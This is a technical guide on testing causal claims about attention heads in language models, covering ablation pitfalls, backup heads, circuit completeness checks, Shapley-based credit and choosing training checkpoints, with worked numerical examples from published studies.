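After removing heads one at a time, Michel and colleagues concluded that most were redundant "given the rest of the model". To find out whether those heads have backups, an experimenter has to remove other heads too, but removing more heads can do damage for reasons unrelated to backups. The experimenter can rule out these reasons one at a time, starting with the checks that take the least effort.

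### Check what the ablation removed

An ablation can go wrong if the code zeroes a slice of the attention output after the layer has multiplied its heads' outputs by an output matrix. That multiplication mixes the heads together, so the code must zero a head's slice beforehand.

Suppose head 1 contributes (1, 2) to the result and head 2 contributes (3, 4), for a total of (4, 6). Zeroing head 1 before the multiplication correctly leaves head 2's contribution, (3, 4). Zeroing the first number afterwards leaves (0, 6), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

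*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports finding this mistake in existing code. In GPT-2 small, the mistaken and correct methods had none of their top five heads in common. A short automated test can catch the error by checking that the ablation changes only the chosen slice and that undoing it restores the original output exactly. Zeroing a slice also lets Gong and colleagues remove single heads from models whose heads share keys and values.

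The experimenter also needs to check the replacement value. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small Qwen3 model two-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected MLP neurons cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect.

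The two methods disagree because these neurons hardly vary. Their values typically differed from their averages by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing removed a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, while resampling replaced it with almost the same signal. The neurons therefore matter, but there is no sign that they carry information about a particular country. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use them after only resampling, or that they store facts about capitals after only zeroing. The comparison with random neurons doesn't reveal either mistake, so it is worth using both kinds of ablation.

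### Use a measure that can register the damage

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic problems. Accuracy can't fall below zero, and it can stay near 100% even when the model loses much of its confidence. The study therefore measured the log of the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

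On the copying task, the log probability of the correct answer averaged −0.83, a typical probability of about 44%. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log probability by 0.41 on average, which reduced the typical probability to about 29%. The logit difference works equally well when a task has one obvious wrong answer.

### Compare with random heads on new examples

If an experimenter tests 144 heads and picks the five whose removal does the most damage, some of that damage will be luck. To avoid this, the study ranked the heads on 100 copying examples and tested the top five on another 100. It compared them with 1,000 random groups of five heads and 1,000 groups drawn from the same layers as the top five. It measured a group's damage by removing each head by itself and averaging the drops in log-probability.

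| Heads | Average damage | Range of the middle 90% of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.412 | – |
| Random, any layer | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random, same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the random groups did as much damage as the top five. The usual formula for the p-value is:

p = (random groups with at least as much damage + 1) / (random groups + 1)

With no matches in 1,000 random groups, p is about 0.001. Testing these groups required no extra runs, because the study had already measured every head and only needed to average the results. Joint ablations require a separate run for each random group, but 20 groups with no matches are enough to bring p just below 0.05.

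Passing this test doesn't show that the heads are specific to copying. The study also measured how much removing them harmed arithmetic. The difference in damage between the two tasks was only weakly distinguishable from the difference for random heads (p = 0.078), and a larger repeat gave p = 0.274. Arithmetic was also a poor comparison, because GPT-2 small can't do it. A task the model performs well would show more clearly whether removing the heads harms other abilities.

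Random controls can also show that a ranking of heads is bad. In the gene-activity model tested in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, removing random heads did more harm than removing the heads that best matched known gene regulation. The researchers also made the top-ranked heads attend equally to everything, and separately zeroed several MLPs, but neither intervention had any effect. They conclude that no group of heads is likely to hold a concentrated regulatory signal. The extra tests make it less likely that the original result was caused by the zeroing method itself. But the equal-attention test used the same ranking, so it can't rule out an important group among the other heads.

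### Remove larger and larger sets

The next step is to remove the top-ranked head, then the top two together, then the top four, eight and so on. At each size, the experimenter should also remove random groups of heads from the same layers, and record the model's error on unrelated text after every removal.

If heads contribute additively, the damage to the logit difference from removing a group should stay close to the sum of the damage from removing each head alone, however large the group is. If the group includes backups, the damage should start small and then exceed that sum as more heads are removed. Similar damage from removing random groups, or a sharp rise in error on unrelated text, suggests that the ablation is harming the model generally. A flat curve is harder to interpret because a ranking based on single ablations puts idle backups near the bottom, so the removed groups may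 not include them until very late.

The set of heads whose removal does the most damage isn't necessarily the best explanation of how a model does a task. Gong and colleagues removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 small together with eight other heads. Accuracy on the indirect object task fell to 71% when the eight were the known backups, and to 18% when they were chosen by a gradient-based method. But removing the heads chosen by the gradient-based method also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much.

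An experimenter can test every subset of a small enough group. Yavuz did this for groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets, using questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and finding it requires identifying Simba first. Replacing the neurons' values with those from a question whose answer is Simba often made the model answer "Simba" to the original question too. In this example, the smallest subset that could switch the answer had four neurons in a Qwen model, eight in a Llama model and seven in a Gemma model.

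The effect grew smoothly with the number of neurons, and adding up the neurons' separate effects predicted most of the differences between subsets. This looks much more like neurons making additive contributions than neurons acting as backups for each other. Yet in 17 of the 28 cases where the full group switched the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch it too.

Those alternatives partly reflect how close the model was to switching anyway, so a count of alternative sets means little without the original margin. Alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where that margin was below 4 logits, but in 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact contrast is tentative.

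### Look for heads that matter more once others are gone

Gong and colleagues designed a method called conditional co-ablation to find backups that a ranking of single ablations would miss. It works as follows:

1. Choose a primary set, S, of heads already known to matter.
2. Remove each other head from the intact model, one at a time, and measure how much the output changes.
3. Remove all of S, and treat the resulting output as the new baseline.
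4. With S still missing, remove each other head again and measure the change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the change in step 2 from the change in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

For a head u, the score is:

score(u) = size(z_S − z_S,u) − size(z_0 − z_u)

Here z stands for the model's logits, and the subscript shows what is missing (0 means nothing). The size of a change v is its variance across all possible next tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities p:

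size(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where v̄ is the weighted average change. Shifting every logit equally therefore has no effect on the score. If removing a backup has an effect of 0 at first and 0.4 once S is missing, its score is 0.4. A purely additive head with an effect of 0.5 both times scores 0, so the method can separate backups from heads that were contributing all along.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small, using the three main name movers as S, and checked how highly it ranked the eight known backups among the other 141 heads. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

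| Ranking method | Chance that the backup ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Damage from removing the head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect with the name movers missing | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Its top eight heads included four of the backups, and its top 20 included six. This took 283 runs in addition to the intact run. Mean ablation, resampling and random noise all gave slightly better results than zeroing.

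To check that the method wasn't just responding to damage, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in layer depth and in the damage caused by their removal. Using these groups as S lowered the score in the table to about 0.40, so finding the backups depends on removing the right heads first.

The benchmark somewhat favours this kind of method, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore assembled a second set of five likely backups using only the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, and single ablation scored 0.444.

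The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. Across four types of head, the method's scores had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much each remaining head offset the loss. For induction in eight other models, removing the heads the method selected did more harm than removing random ones, but in three of them, removing the heads ranked highest by single ablation did even more harm. This may be because induction relies less on idle backups, as Rushing and Nanda's informal observations suggest.

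Removing one head and then testing the others one at a time can also miss redundancy. Suppose head A performs a task and either B or C can replace it. With A removed, B and C can each make up for the loss of the other, so removing either one alone might have no measured effect. In practice, backups usually have some effect in the intact model, which makes them easier to find. But a null result from these single removals doesn't rule out backups, so the experimenter should also try removing the remaining heads in groups.

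### Test whether the proposed circuit is complete

Once a set of heads looks like the full circuit, Wang and colleagues recommend testing how it behaves when parts are missing. Let M be the whole model, C the proposed circuit, and F the average logit difference when only the listed components are active. C is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). It is complete if the following number is small for every subset K of the circuit:

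incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a model has two parallel circuits. Each can produce a logit difference of 3.5 alone, and together they also produce 3.5. A researcher who has found only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. But if the removed set K is that whole circuit, the logit difference falls to 0 in the proposed circuit and stays at 3.5 in the model, so the incompleteness is 3.5.

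A complete circuit could still contain irrelevant components. It is minimal if, for every component v, there is some subset K of the others for which this number is large:

minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

In the same example, removing v from one circuit has no effect while the other circuit is working. If the other circuit is removed first, as the set K, removing v lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0. A component can therefore pass the minimality test even if it matters only after its backup is gone.

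Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup or negative name movers came within 0.1, so an experimenter who checked only faithfulness would have favoured the less complete circuit.

Testing every K was infeasible, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing ten random subsets and each class of heads gave low incompleteness for the larger circuit. But a greedy search, which built up K one component at a time to maximize incompleteness, found subsets with values up to 3.09. The circuit is therefore still incomplete, and the random subsets hadn't revealed this. Every component passed the minimality test, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

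### Share the credit, or search for the smallest set

Shapley values offer another way to credit heads that can replace one another. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies them to attention heads. If we start with no heads active and switch them on one by one, a head's Shapley value is the improvement in the model's performance when that head is switched on, averaged over every possible order.

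A head's Shapley value is the performance it adds, averaged over every order in which the heads could be added. With two parallel heads, either one alone raises performance from 0 to 1. Head A adds 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Head B also gets 0.5, whereas single ablation would give both heads zero. But two serial heads, which only work together, get the same values, since A adds 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second. So do two additive heads that each contribute half. Shapley values show that a head matters, but the experimenter still needs joint ablations to find out whether it has a backup.

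Calculating the values exactly requires testing every subset of heads, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead estimates each head's contribution from runs that each remove 75% of the heads. Removing more than half of the heads at once gave a better ranking, meaning that fewer top-ranked heads were needed to reach the same performance.

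A two-head example suggests why. If head A has one backup and each run removes a random 75% of heads, the backup is missing about 75% of the time, so A's average effect is 0.75. If each run removes only 12.5%, A's average effect is 0.125. But heavy removal makes serial heads look less important, because a head that needs a partner has it in only 25% of runs. It also takes the model further from normal operation.

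An experimenter can look for a small destroying set with a greedy search, which in each round removes the head whose loss does the most additional damage. Removing five heads from GPT-2 small this way takes 710 runs, while testing every group of five would take about 481 million. The search can miss two heads that back each other up perfectly, because removing either one in the first round has no effect.

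A greedy search can also select more heads than necessary. Suppose removing head A alone does 0.2 units of damage and removing B or C alone does 0.1, but removing B and C together destroys the behaviour. The search starts with A and ends with all three. Putting each head back in turn would show that A wasn't needed. This check removes unnecessary heads but doesn't guarantee that the remaining set is the smallest possible.

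### Test what the heads can do, on more than one kind of input

An experimenter can test whether a set of heads is sufficient by ablating all the others, or by copying the set's outputs into a run on a different prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

A test of a circuit made of connections needs to switch off everything outside that circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 75 circuits for copying in five Pythia models. The paper tests them first by keeping only the selected connections, then by keeping every outgoing connection from any component that had at least one selected connection. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test than in the first. Much of a circuit's apparent success can therefore come from routes that the search had left out.

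Repeating the search also produced different circuits that did the same job. In all but the smallest model, a core set of connections common to most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that most searches find. An experimenter looking for redundancy can also use the connections that appear in only some of the circuits, since they may be alternative routes to remove together.

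The choice of input can matter as much as the choice of heads. In one example, Qwen1.5-1.8B is given a prompt that lists a peach, an orange, a grape and a mango, then repeats three of them and asks for the fourth. The missing fruit is the mango in the clean version and the orange in the corrupted version. The table gives the mango logit minus the orange logit, with and without the 16 attention heads of layer 12.

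| | Clean: mango missing | Corrupted: orange missing | Difference between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | +9.35 | −10.72 | 20.07 |
| Layer 12 heads zeroed | +8.66 | +0.08 | 8.58 |

On the clean prompt, removing the heads reduces the margin by only 7%, which could suggest that other layers do the same work. On the corrupted prompt, the model no longer favors the right answer. Copying the layer's attention output from the clean run into the corrupted run moves the score 80% of the way to the clean value.

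Redundancy on the clean prompt could explain this result, but there is a simpler possible explanation. Zeroing the heads reduces the difference between the prompts by 11.5, or about 5.7 on each side, and also shifts both scores about 5.1 towards mango. These two changes almost cancel out on the clean prompt but add up on the corrupted one. The layer could therefore be supplying more than half of the information that separates the prompts, even though a test on the clean prompt alone finds almost no damage. This is one pair of prompts in one model, but it shows why an experimenter should test both answers and average the damage.

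Restoring components one at a time can also understate their combined effect. In the same example, copying over either head 4 or head 9 of layer 12 alone recovers 17% of the difference, while copying over both recovers 75%.

### Remove the circuit and search again

If a behaviour has a backup circuit, an experimenter should be able to find it after removing the main one. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tried this with animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. A model should favour a word like "engineer" after "The bridge was inspected by the" and a word like "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the".

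They ranked the connections in four models, including GPT-2 small and models with three to four billion parameters. They removed a connection by giving it the value it would have had in the other sentence. Removing the top 20 connections left less than 10% of the models' ability to distinguish the sentences. Every other set of 20 they tried left at least 58%.

They then removed those 20 connections and searched the rest of each model for a new circuit. The best one recovered only 1.6% to 5.6% of the original effect, depending on the model. When they removed the whole original circuit, which had 2% to 13% of the model's connections, the best new one recovered less than 0.1%. Some behaviours therefore don't seem to have a compact backup, so redundancy needs to be demonstrated for each behaviour.

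The second search adds less than it seems to, because removing the top 20 connections had already left all the others working, so a strong backup should have kept the behaviour going without any search. The more important limitation is that one of the most important connections removed was from the input to the first MLP, which carries information about the verb. If two parallel routes both depend on that information, replacing it with information about the other verb disables both. Removing only later components would better test for backups among them. Punzo and colleagues also acknowledge that a backup could be spread over too many connections for their search to find, or might appear only on different text.

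### What each null result allows us to conclude

Each row of the table assumes that the experimenter has passed the checks in the rows above and still found no meaningful damage.

| Test with no damage | What we can conclude | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one head, measured by accuracy | The model still answers these examples correctly | The code removed the wrong thing, or the model became less confident |
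| Repeating it with checked code, zeroing and resampling, and a continuous measure | The model doesn't need this head while the others are present | Other heads replace it, or later components offset the loss |
| Removing growing sets of ranked heads, on new examples and with both answers | None of the tested sets is necessary | The ranking missed the important heads |
| Removing known heads, then each remaining head | No remaining head is individually necessary once the known ones are gone | Two or more backups cover for one another |
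| Removing every head in a layer | The behaviour doesn't need that layer's heads on these inputs | The heads contribute, but other layers can replace them |

Each conclusion applies only to the inputs, measure and sets of heads tested, so the experimenter should report all three. For example, they might write that removing head 3, alone or with any one other head in its layer, lowered the logit difference by less than 0.1. They should also give the margin of error, since an experiment with few examples could miss a real effect.

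## At which training stages should a causal claim be tested?

The right checkpoint depends on the claim. A statement such as "these heads are responsible for copying" could mean three different things.

| Claim | Most relevant checkpoints | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| These heads built the behaviour | The last before formation and the first after it | Change the heads before or during formation and see whether the behaviour appears |
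| These heads carry the behaviour in the finished model | The version people use | Remove the heads singly and together |
| This algorithm carries the behaviour, whichever heads are involved | Several after formation | Identify the heads again each time and test whether each step still matters |

Suppose head A helps a model learn to copy, but by the end of training head B has taken over the copying, using the same algorithm. An experimenter who tested only one checkpoint could easily credit the wrong head.

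### Showing that heads built a behaviour

Ablating a head at the formation checkpoint can show that the model uses the head once the behaviour exists, but not that the head was necessary for the behaviour to develop, since another head might have learned the same function. Ablation before formation is even less useful because there is no behaviour to remove yet. It makes more sense then to add something and see whether the behaviour appears early.

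Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, transferred attention patterns between training checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. For a given prompt, they found the first checkpoint at which the model's top prediction was right, and the checkpoint just before it. They then ran the earlier checkpoint but gave one head the attention pattern it has in the later one. The head still used its weights from the earlier checkpoint to transform whatever it attended to.

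After trying every head, the researchers took the 16 that most raised the probability of the right token and changed them all together. This recovered most of the improvement between the two checkpoints, and changing fewer heads recovered less. This is good evidence that the model's main difficulty was learning where to attend. The evidence about these particular heads is weaker, because the researchers chose them using the same prompt they tested them on. Other heads might have learned the same attention patterns if these 16 had been unavailable.

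A more direct test would be to resume training from the last checkpoint before the behaviour appears, keeping the chosen heads switched off throughout. If the behaviour appears no later than it does when random heads from the same layers are switched off, the chosen heads weren't necessary for learning it.

Dong intervened similarly on the training of Pythia 70M. After extra training on ordinary text, the model no longer learned to copy when trained on a mix that included repeated passages. Resetting the matrices that determine where heads attend restored learning in all six runs, while resetting those that determine what heads copy restored it in none. Dong tested types of weight rather than particular heads, but an experimenter could reset selected heads in the same way.

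### The case for testing near formation

Dong recommends ablating single heads just after a behaviour appears, before the model has developed interchangeable copies of them. Using only a test of the behaviour, this procedure found the circuit known from earlier research in 10 of 11 combinations of ability and model size. Ablating single heads in the fully trained versions of the two larger models had found nothing.

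Testing early also requires fewer ablations, one per head instead of one for every pair or larger group. Even if the experimenter mainly cares about the finished model, the early results provide a short list of heads to remove together later.

The main objection to testing early in training is that the early circuit may not be the final one. In Pythia 1B and OLMoE, most of the first induction heads later lost the induction pattern. But some parts of a circuit may last longer than others. Dong found that the previous-token head was necessary for copying at every model size and checkpoint where any single head was necessary.

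New circuits can also work on a narrower range of inputs than mature ones. Dong trained models to copy passages that repeated every 128 tokens and found that the new ability didn't carry over to passages repeating every 64. An ablation at that stage could identify heads that matter for copying at only one distance.

Single removals aren't always most informative early in training, either. In Sahasrabudhe's small lookup model, they did the most damage after the transition was complete. In the bracket experiments on Pythia 1B, single removals of first-layer heads accounted for much more of the joint damage at the end of training than at step 32,000. Testing near formation is a good way to find candidates, but redundancy isn't necessarily lowest then.

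### Deciding when formation happens

A behaviour can appear later than the attention pattern behind it, so "formation" needs a definition. In Dong's Pythia 160M results, exact copying took about 1.27 times as many training steps as the induction pattern to pass its threshold, and the ability to learn new labels from a few examples took about five times as many.

Timing also varies between training runs and between prompts. Baherwani and colleagues tested ten training runs of each model size, and some of the smaller models never learned their repetition task. For copying, a single model began to get different prompts right at different checkpoints. The researchers compared the 16 most influential heads for pairs of prompts in seven runs of Pythia 410M. The average overlap was 0.23, compared with 0.05 for random heads, but it ranged from 0.07 to 0.46 between runs. An experimenter can date formation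 precisely with a single prompt, but needs many prompts to identify the heads that matter for the task in general.

Dong reports that in five Pythia models, the induction pattern passed its threshold after about 1.24 times as many steps as the previous-token pattern. The same ratio predicted the timing in six other Pythia models with a median error of 5%. Dong presents this as a counterexample to the claim that the timing of formation is random, but the two are compatible, since the previous-token pattern could appear at an unpredictable time and the induction pattern could still follow at a predictable interval. Someone training a new model could use the ratio to decide when to save more checkpoints. If the previous-token pattern appeared at step 1,000, they could expect the induction pattern at about step 1,240.

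### The case for testing only the finished model

Someone who wants to know whether removing a head will change a model's behaviour should test the version they plan to use, because results from a different checkpoint can't show this. Joint ablations can reveal redundancy in the finished model without earlier checkpoints, which most developers don't publish.

Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm for indirect object identification stays stable during training. This also supports testing a single late checkpoint when the claim is about the algorithm, but not when it is about which heads mattered earlier in training.

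Which checkpoint counts as final is also unclear. Tigges and colleagues point out that developers often continue to train or fine-tune models after pre-training, while most circuit research stops at the end of pre-training. Their experiments don't cover fine-tuning either. The apparent importance of a circuit in OLMo-2-1B fell sharply after annealing. In Senthil Kumar's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning roughly halved the size of the circuits. Testing a causal claim at the end of the main training run may therefore be a poor substitute for testing it on the released model.

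Joint ablations on the released model are enough to test a claim about which of its heads produce a behaviour. Experimenters need to test earlier checkpoints when the claim is about how the behaviour arose, or when they want to know why removing a particular head has no effect.

### Comparing early and late results

The table shows what an experimenter could conclude from removing the same head or set of heads at an early and a late checkpoint. These conclusions apply if the model performs the task well at both checkpoints and removing random heads does little harm.

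| When removal does damage | One head removed | A set removed together | Test to decide between the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early only | The head lost its role, or other heads can now replace it | The set lost its role, or heads outside it can now replace it | At the late checkpoint, remove the possible replacements, both with and without the original heads |
| Late only | The head gained a role, or it lost its backups | The set gained a role, or other heads could replace it earlier | At the early checkpoint, remove the heads that mattered then, both with and without this head or set |
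| Both | The head kept its role, or moved to another necessary one | The same members matter at both stages, or different ones do | At each stage, test what information each head supplies and remove smaller groups |
| Neither | The head has no role, or has backups at both stages | The set has no role, or heads outside it can replace it at both stages | Remove larger sets at both stages, and test a checkpoint in between |

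Several of these patterns appear in published work. In Rivière and Trott's smallest model, removing one head hurt performance earlier in training, and removing another hurt it later. In Xu's recall model, removing four first-layer heads together hurt performance at every stage tested.

The example below illustrates the further test when removing one head does damage only early in training. The numbers are invented and are logit differences between the right and wrong answers. Head A matters at formation, and heads B and C are possible replacements.

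| Heads removed | At formation | At the end, if A lost its role | At the end, if A, B and C can replace one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A | 0.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| B and C | 1.9 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| A, B and C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Removing A lowers the logit difference by 90% at formation but by only 2.5% at the end. Removing all three heads destroys the behaviour in both of the final columns, so we can't determine what happened to A from that experiment alone. The decisive test is to remove B and C while keeping A. A can still do the job if the difference stays at 3.7, but not if it falls to 0.2.

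An intermediate result, such as 2.0, would suggest that A can do part of the job.

### What can go wrong at early checkpoints

The most basic problem with testing early is that the model may not be able to do the task yet. Removing a head from Sahasrabudhe's model before the transition did almost no harm, but this doesn't show that the heads had backups. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits found at early checkpoints, when performance is poor, generally mean little.

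Li and Subramani found ablations of OLMo-2-1B hard to interpret on several tasks because the intact model scored close to chance for most of training, until annealing. Its accuracy then rose from 2% to 37% on addition, from 27% to 60% on easy science questions, and from 38% to 98% on questions about the colours of objects.

A score can also start below chance, as Dong reports for every task that asks a model to choose between given answers. If a model with two choices is right only 40% of the time, an ablation that makes it guess at random will raise its accuracy to 50%. This increase doesn't show that the removed heads had been working against the behaviour being studied.

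**Attention sinks can look like part of the circuit.** When Baherwani and colleagues copied later attention patterns into earlier checkpoints, many of the heads with the largest effects were turning into attention sinks. They excluded any head whose attention to the first token rose at every position between the two checkpoints. For example, a head that went from 10% to 30% at every position would be excluded, even if another token still got more of its attention. They had first considered excluding heads in which every position attended most strongly to the first token, but this missed heads that were partway through the change.

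This filter makes the remaining heads easier to interpret, but the excluded heads may still have had a causal role. A head that moves its attention to the first token may stop adding unhelpful information, which could improve the answer. An experimenter should report the results with and without these heads, and describe the attention sinks separately.

The timing of this problem depends on the model. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports that 11% of Pythia 1B's heads were sinks after about six billion tokens, the checkpoint at which several induction heads first passed the screen. In OLMo 1B, no heads were sinks at 52 billion tokens, 7% were at 117 billion, and 70% were at 264 billion. Sinks in OLMo are therefore more likely to confuse comparisons between checkpoints in the middle of training than tests of how induction forms.

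Technical mistakes can hide a change during training or make it look as if something changed when it didn't. Early attention values in Pythia 1B are too small for 16-bit numbers to represent, so the study had to use 32-bit numbers. Dong also found that a download site supplied the same weights for every checkpoint, an error noticed because the supposedly untrained model performed like a trained one. Testing the step-0 model is an easy way to catch this.

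### Make damage comparable across checkpoints

A loss of ten percentage points means more when a model is barely above chance than when it is nearly perfect. To allow for this, an experimenter can divide the loss by the amount of performance that was available to lose:

normalised damage = (intact score − ablated score) / (intact score − chance score)

Suppose a task has four equally likely answers, so chance accuracy is 25%. If removing a head lowers accuracy from 40% to 30%, the normalised damage is 10/15, or 67%. If removing it later in training lowers accuracy from 95% to 85%, the normalised damage is 10/70, or 14%.

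Xu's recall results show why this matters. The table divides the drop by intact accuracy, without subtracting a chance score.

| Training step | Intact accuracy | Accuracy without the four heads | Drop in points | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 98.2% | 39.6% | 58.6 | 60% |
| 4,000 | 84.3% | 15.1% | 69.2 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 17.3% | 82.2 | 83% |

Removing these heads lowers accuracy by considerably more points at step 10,000 than at step 4,000, but the share of accuracy lost barely changes. The larger drop mostly reflects the intact model's higher accuracy rather than greater dependence on these heads.

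Normalising doesn't make a test reliable when the intact model scores close to chance. If intact accuracy is 27% and chance is 25%, a one-point drop gives a normalised damage of 50%. With 200 test questions, that drop is only two answers. It is better to set a minimum intact score in advance and report no normalised damage below it.

The same correction works for the logit difference, with zero as the chance score, but it can make a head seem to decline when it hasn't changed. If a head always adds 1.0 while the rest of the model improves, removing it lowers a logit difference of 2.0 by half but a later difference of 4.0 by only a quarter. Experimenters should therefore also report the original scores and the damage from random controls.

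### Choose the heads again at each stage

Heads join and leave a circuit during training, so a list of the circuit's heads from one checkpoint can be misleading at another. Screening by one attention pattern can also miss heads that do another necessary step, as it missed duplicate-token heads in OLMoE.

The experimenter should make a new list of heads at each checkpoint and test every list at every later checkpoint. With one early and one late list, this means removing the early heads, the late heads, and both groups together at each checkpoint. The random controls also need new runs at each checkpoint.

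The threshold for making the lists may not need to change. To see how often heads look selective by chance, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* measured attention to random positions in Pythia 1B. The 99th percentile of these measurements was about 1.5 to 2.1 times the baseline at five checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end of training. The study's threshold of 50 was far above this usual noise at all five checkpoints, although a few isolated measurements exceeded the threshold.

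### A minimal set of checkpoints

An experimenter who wants to test all three kinds of claim needs at least six checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Main experiment | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Just before formation | Copy in attention patterns from the formation checkpoint | Which changes are enough to produce the behaviour? |
| At formation | Remove every head alone, then the top heads together | Which heads carry the new behaviour? |
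| Mid-training | Remove the early heads, the current heads and both groups | Have the heads changed, or have backups appeared? |
| Just before annealing | Repeat the mid-training tests | What does the main training run leave in place? |
| After annealing | Repeat with the same prompts and new lists | Did the last stage of pre-training change the result? |
| After fine-tuning | Repeat on the version people use | Does the claim hold for the released model? |

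To test a claim about the algorithm, the experimenter should also measure each proposed step at every checkpoint after formation. To show that training needed particular heads, they would need another experiment that disables those heads during training.

Six checkpoints can't show exactly when a change happened, and a temporary change could start and end between two of them. If results differ between two neighbouring checkpoints, the next step is to test one halfway between them.

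The ablations are feasible for a small model. With 256 heads, the experimenter could make one intact run and 256 single-head removals at each checkpoint, then remove ranked groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 heads. They could also remove the heads on the early list, those on the current list, and both together. With 20 random controls for each of these seven groups, each checkpoint would take 404 runs. Six checkpoints would take about 2,400 runs, or 480,000 prompts if each run used 200. Checking the proposed algorithm and retraining the model would take additional compute.

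Baherwani and colleagues used a binary search to find the formation checkpoint. Each step tests the checkpoint halfway through the remaining range and discards the half that can't contain the transition, so searching Pythia's 154 checkpoints takes only about eight tests. The search works only if the model keeps the ability once it has learned it, so it helps to test a few later checkpoints too.

The greater difficulty is that developers don't publish all the necessary weights.

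| Model | Earliest published checkpoint | Limit for studying induction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Untrained model | Checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart for much of the period when induction forms |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion tokens | One induction head already passes the screen |
| OLMoE | 20 billion tokens | Five induction heads already pass the screen |

Pythia is therefore the better choice for studying formation. It also has ten training runs for each size up to 410 million parameters, so researchers can check whether a result depends on one random starting point. OLMo-2-1B is more useful for studying the end of pre-training because it has checkpoints from before and after annealing.

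If no suitable fine-tuned version exists, an experimenter can fine-tune the model and save checkpoints along the way. They should also train a second copy on ordinary text for the same number of steps and with the same learning rates. If the heads change equally in both copies, the fine-tuning data probably wasn't the cause. A similar comparison could separate the effects of annealing's new data from those of its falling learning rate, but it requires repeating the whole annealing run for each version.
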